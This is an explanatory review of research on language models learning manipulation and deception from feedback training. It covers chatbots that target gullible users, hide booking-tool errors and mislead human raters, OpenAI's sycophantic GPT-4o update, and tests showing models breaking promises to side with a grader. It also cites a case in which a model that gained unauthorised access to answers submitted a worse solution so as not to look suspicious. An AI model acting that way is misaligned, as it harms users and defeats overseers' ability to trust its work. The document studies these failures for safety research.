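*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* found that even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and treated the other 98% appropriately. The researchers' summary of the study adds that the harm to gameable users hardly depended on their share of users. It suggests that the number of examples matters more than the proportion, just as a language model can learn about Paris without Paris filling 5% of its training data.

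Some invented ratings show why targeting pays. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement at 9 and sound advice at 4, while the others rate encouragement at 2 and sound advice at 8. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourage only the gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.1, which a developer could easily miss, but it raises the ratings from gameable users by 5 points.

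The chatbot has to tell the two groups apart. In further tests, the researchers made half the users gameable and varied the clues:

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Only their favourite colour in the notes (red, not blue) | The chatbot learned to target them faster than it did from notes about gullibility |
| No notes, but clear differences in the first message | It also learned faster |
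| No notes, and only subtle differences in the first message | It struggled in conversations with one reply but succeeded in those with two |
| Nothing at the start | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with other users |

The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the chatbot more careful. In the last test, the chatbot could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went, and it often misjudged them.

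These tests don't show that a chatbot could find a 2% minority from weak clues. Under the invented ratings, encouragement earns a higher expected rating only if the user is more than 55% likely to be gameable. A slight hint is enough to reach that threshold when half of all users are gameable, but when only 2% are, a clue must be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The notes in the 2% experiment were that strong. A commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversations might have equally strong clues, but the experiment did not test whether it would.

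### Adding safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on user feedback. One was to mix publicly available safety data, including Anthropic's HH dataset, into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix.

The safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores on public tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought it had become safer. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the starting model, because the tests contain none of the clues that trigger its harmful behaviour.

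The other approach used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried adding the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case and none solved the problem.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but it then learned to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and worried that reading subtitles might be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user never learned about the error. The researchers had told the judge that users could not see tool errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

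The filters failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle steering, which stayed in the training data. In the therapy and political settings, most of the remaining conversations were harmless, but the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers suggest that it extrapolated. If users prefer a sympathetic reply to a neutral one, and an indulgent reply to a sympathetic one, a model may move on to outright encouragement without seeing an example of it. If that is right, removing every harmful reply isn't enough to make feedback safe.

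In a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Micah Carroll compared removing manipulation from a model to whack-a-mole. Removing one kind leaves the reward for manipulation in place, so another appears, possibly one that is harder to detect. A listener asked whether developers could train a model to recognise gameable users and leave out their feedback. Carroll thought the idea interesting but had not tested it. Leaving out their feedback would also remove those users' influence on how the chatbot treats them.

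### What simulated users cannot show

The simulations can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who followed harmful advice had good experiences. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same Llama model that the chatbot started from, which may have made it easier to please than a person. The simulation also labelled the best and worst conversations automatically, whereas real users choose whether to click thumbs up or thumbs down.

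Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter if even a small group of real users gives gameable feedback. They considered an experiment with real users too costly and, for these settings, possibly unethical. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This pattern fits their explanation, but it could also reflect who uses those platforms or how much safety training the chatbots had.

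To study the chatbot's motives, the researchers asked a version trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. In their instructions, they repeatedly asked for the reason behind each goal. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely gave openly harmful motives alone. In one case, it planned to validate a man's beliefs about drugs "to keep him coming back to therapy".

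This is weak evidence that the chatbot aimed at winning approval. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The chatbot can succeed in the favourite-colour test by learning that encouragement works on people who own red things, without representing why they give a thumbs-up. The study shows that models can learn to target people, but not that they intend to manipulate them.

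### Raters misled about answers and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people checking programs mostly write a few simple tests.

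Then 35 people with experience in reading tasks judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether a model's output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but people's judgements changed:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
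| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the case, so the increase was not confined to a few careless raters. The evaluators who judged programs also spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

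The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models trained on the true measure of correctness misled people far less often and became more accurate.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training setup. The code cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passages, so they couldn't check the answers, and a model that couldn't find the right answer could improve only by sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98%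 of the time.

They then repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both the model and the scorer the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern, in which the scorer's reward rose while accuracy fell, did not recur, so it also depended on other details of the setup.

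Wen replied that the scorer lacked the passage because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the programming experiment or the version that learned from similar arguments. They found, however, that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code.

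The evaluators made real errors, whatever caused them. In the question-answering task, the objective clearly rewarded persuasion over accuracy, and the trained models persuaded people of more wrong answers. But the result doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model and the scorer have the information they need. The programming result is less affected, since that model got its reward by passing real tests. Neither experiment shows that a model intended to mislead anyone. A program optimised to pass easy tests will tend to pass the easy tests that people write, even if the model has no representation of those people.

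Williams and colleagues had cited this study as evidence that feedback gaming also works on real people. Carroll, who helped lead the Williams study, also co-wrote the criticism. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

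OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with several reward signals at once. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes some of these signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

The update of 25 April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

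For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal 0.3, the honest reply leads by 0.25. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.25, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

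OpenAI's checks before the launch had not stopped the update. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted their reaction over the testers' doubts. Such trials share a weakness with the new training signal. They rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so flattery looks like an improvement if people click thumbs-up for it.

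OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it can also reward slower kinds of influence.

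The sequence of events is good evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal's role, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the model with and without that signal. OpenAI also gave no evidence about whether the model aimed at approval, and training on a signal that favours agreeable replies could produce the behaviour without that aim.

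### Does reinforcement learning make a model side with its grader?

A model that aims at approval and a model that tries to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. (A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training, such as a set of tests for code.) Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

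1. The researchers take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. Both copies do the same coding tasks.
3. If each copy writes in the style that it believes the grader rewards, the model is siding with the grader.

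The documents give the two parties opposite preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. The researchers also avoided stating preferences in the task instructions, because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly.

The method was tested on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

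They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had not had safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew during training. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

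| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading documents that described a grader that rewards finished tasks. This is consistent with the snapshot having already expected such a grader. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

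Training that rewarded cheating increased models' shift towards the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by tampering with the tests. On short programming tasks, the trained model's average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

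This is stronger evidence about aims than the other cases, because the researchers changed only the model's beliefs about what each party wanted, and its behaviour changed accordingly. The researchers don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose. The evidence of growth comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure.

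The models in these tests sided with the grader by acting on what they believed it rewarded. The tests did not measure whether the models would try to change the grader's preferences or deceive it. The deception was aimed at the supervisor, whose wishes conflicted with the grader's.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview in which the model tried to mislead whoever might check its work. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This aim appears in the model's reasoning, so the case is more direct evidence of intent than flattery or faulty programs are. But it is a single episode, and it does not show that training had rewarded the model for avoiding suspicion.
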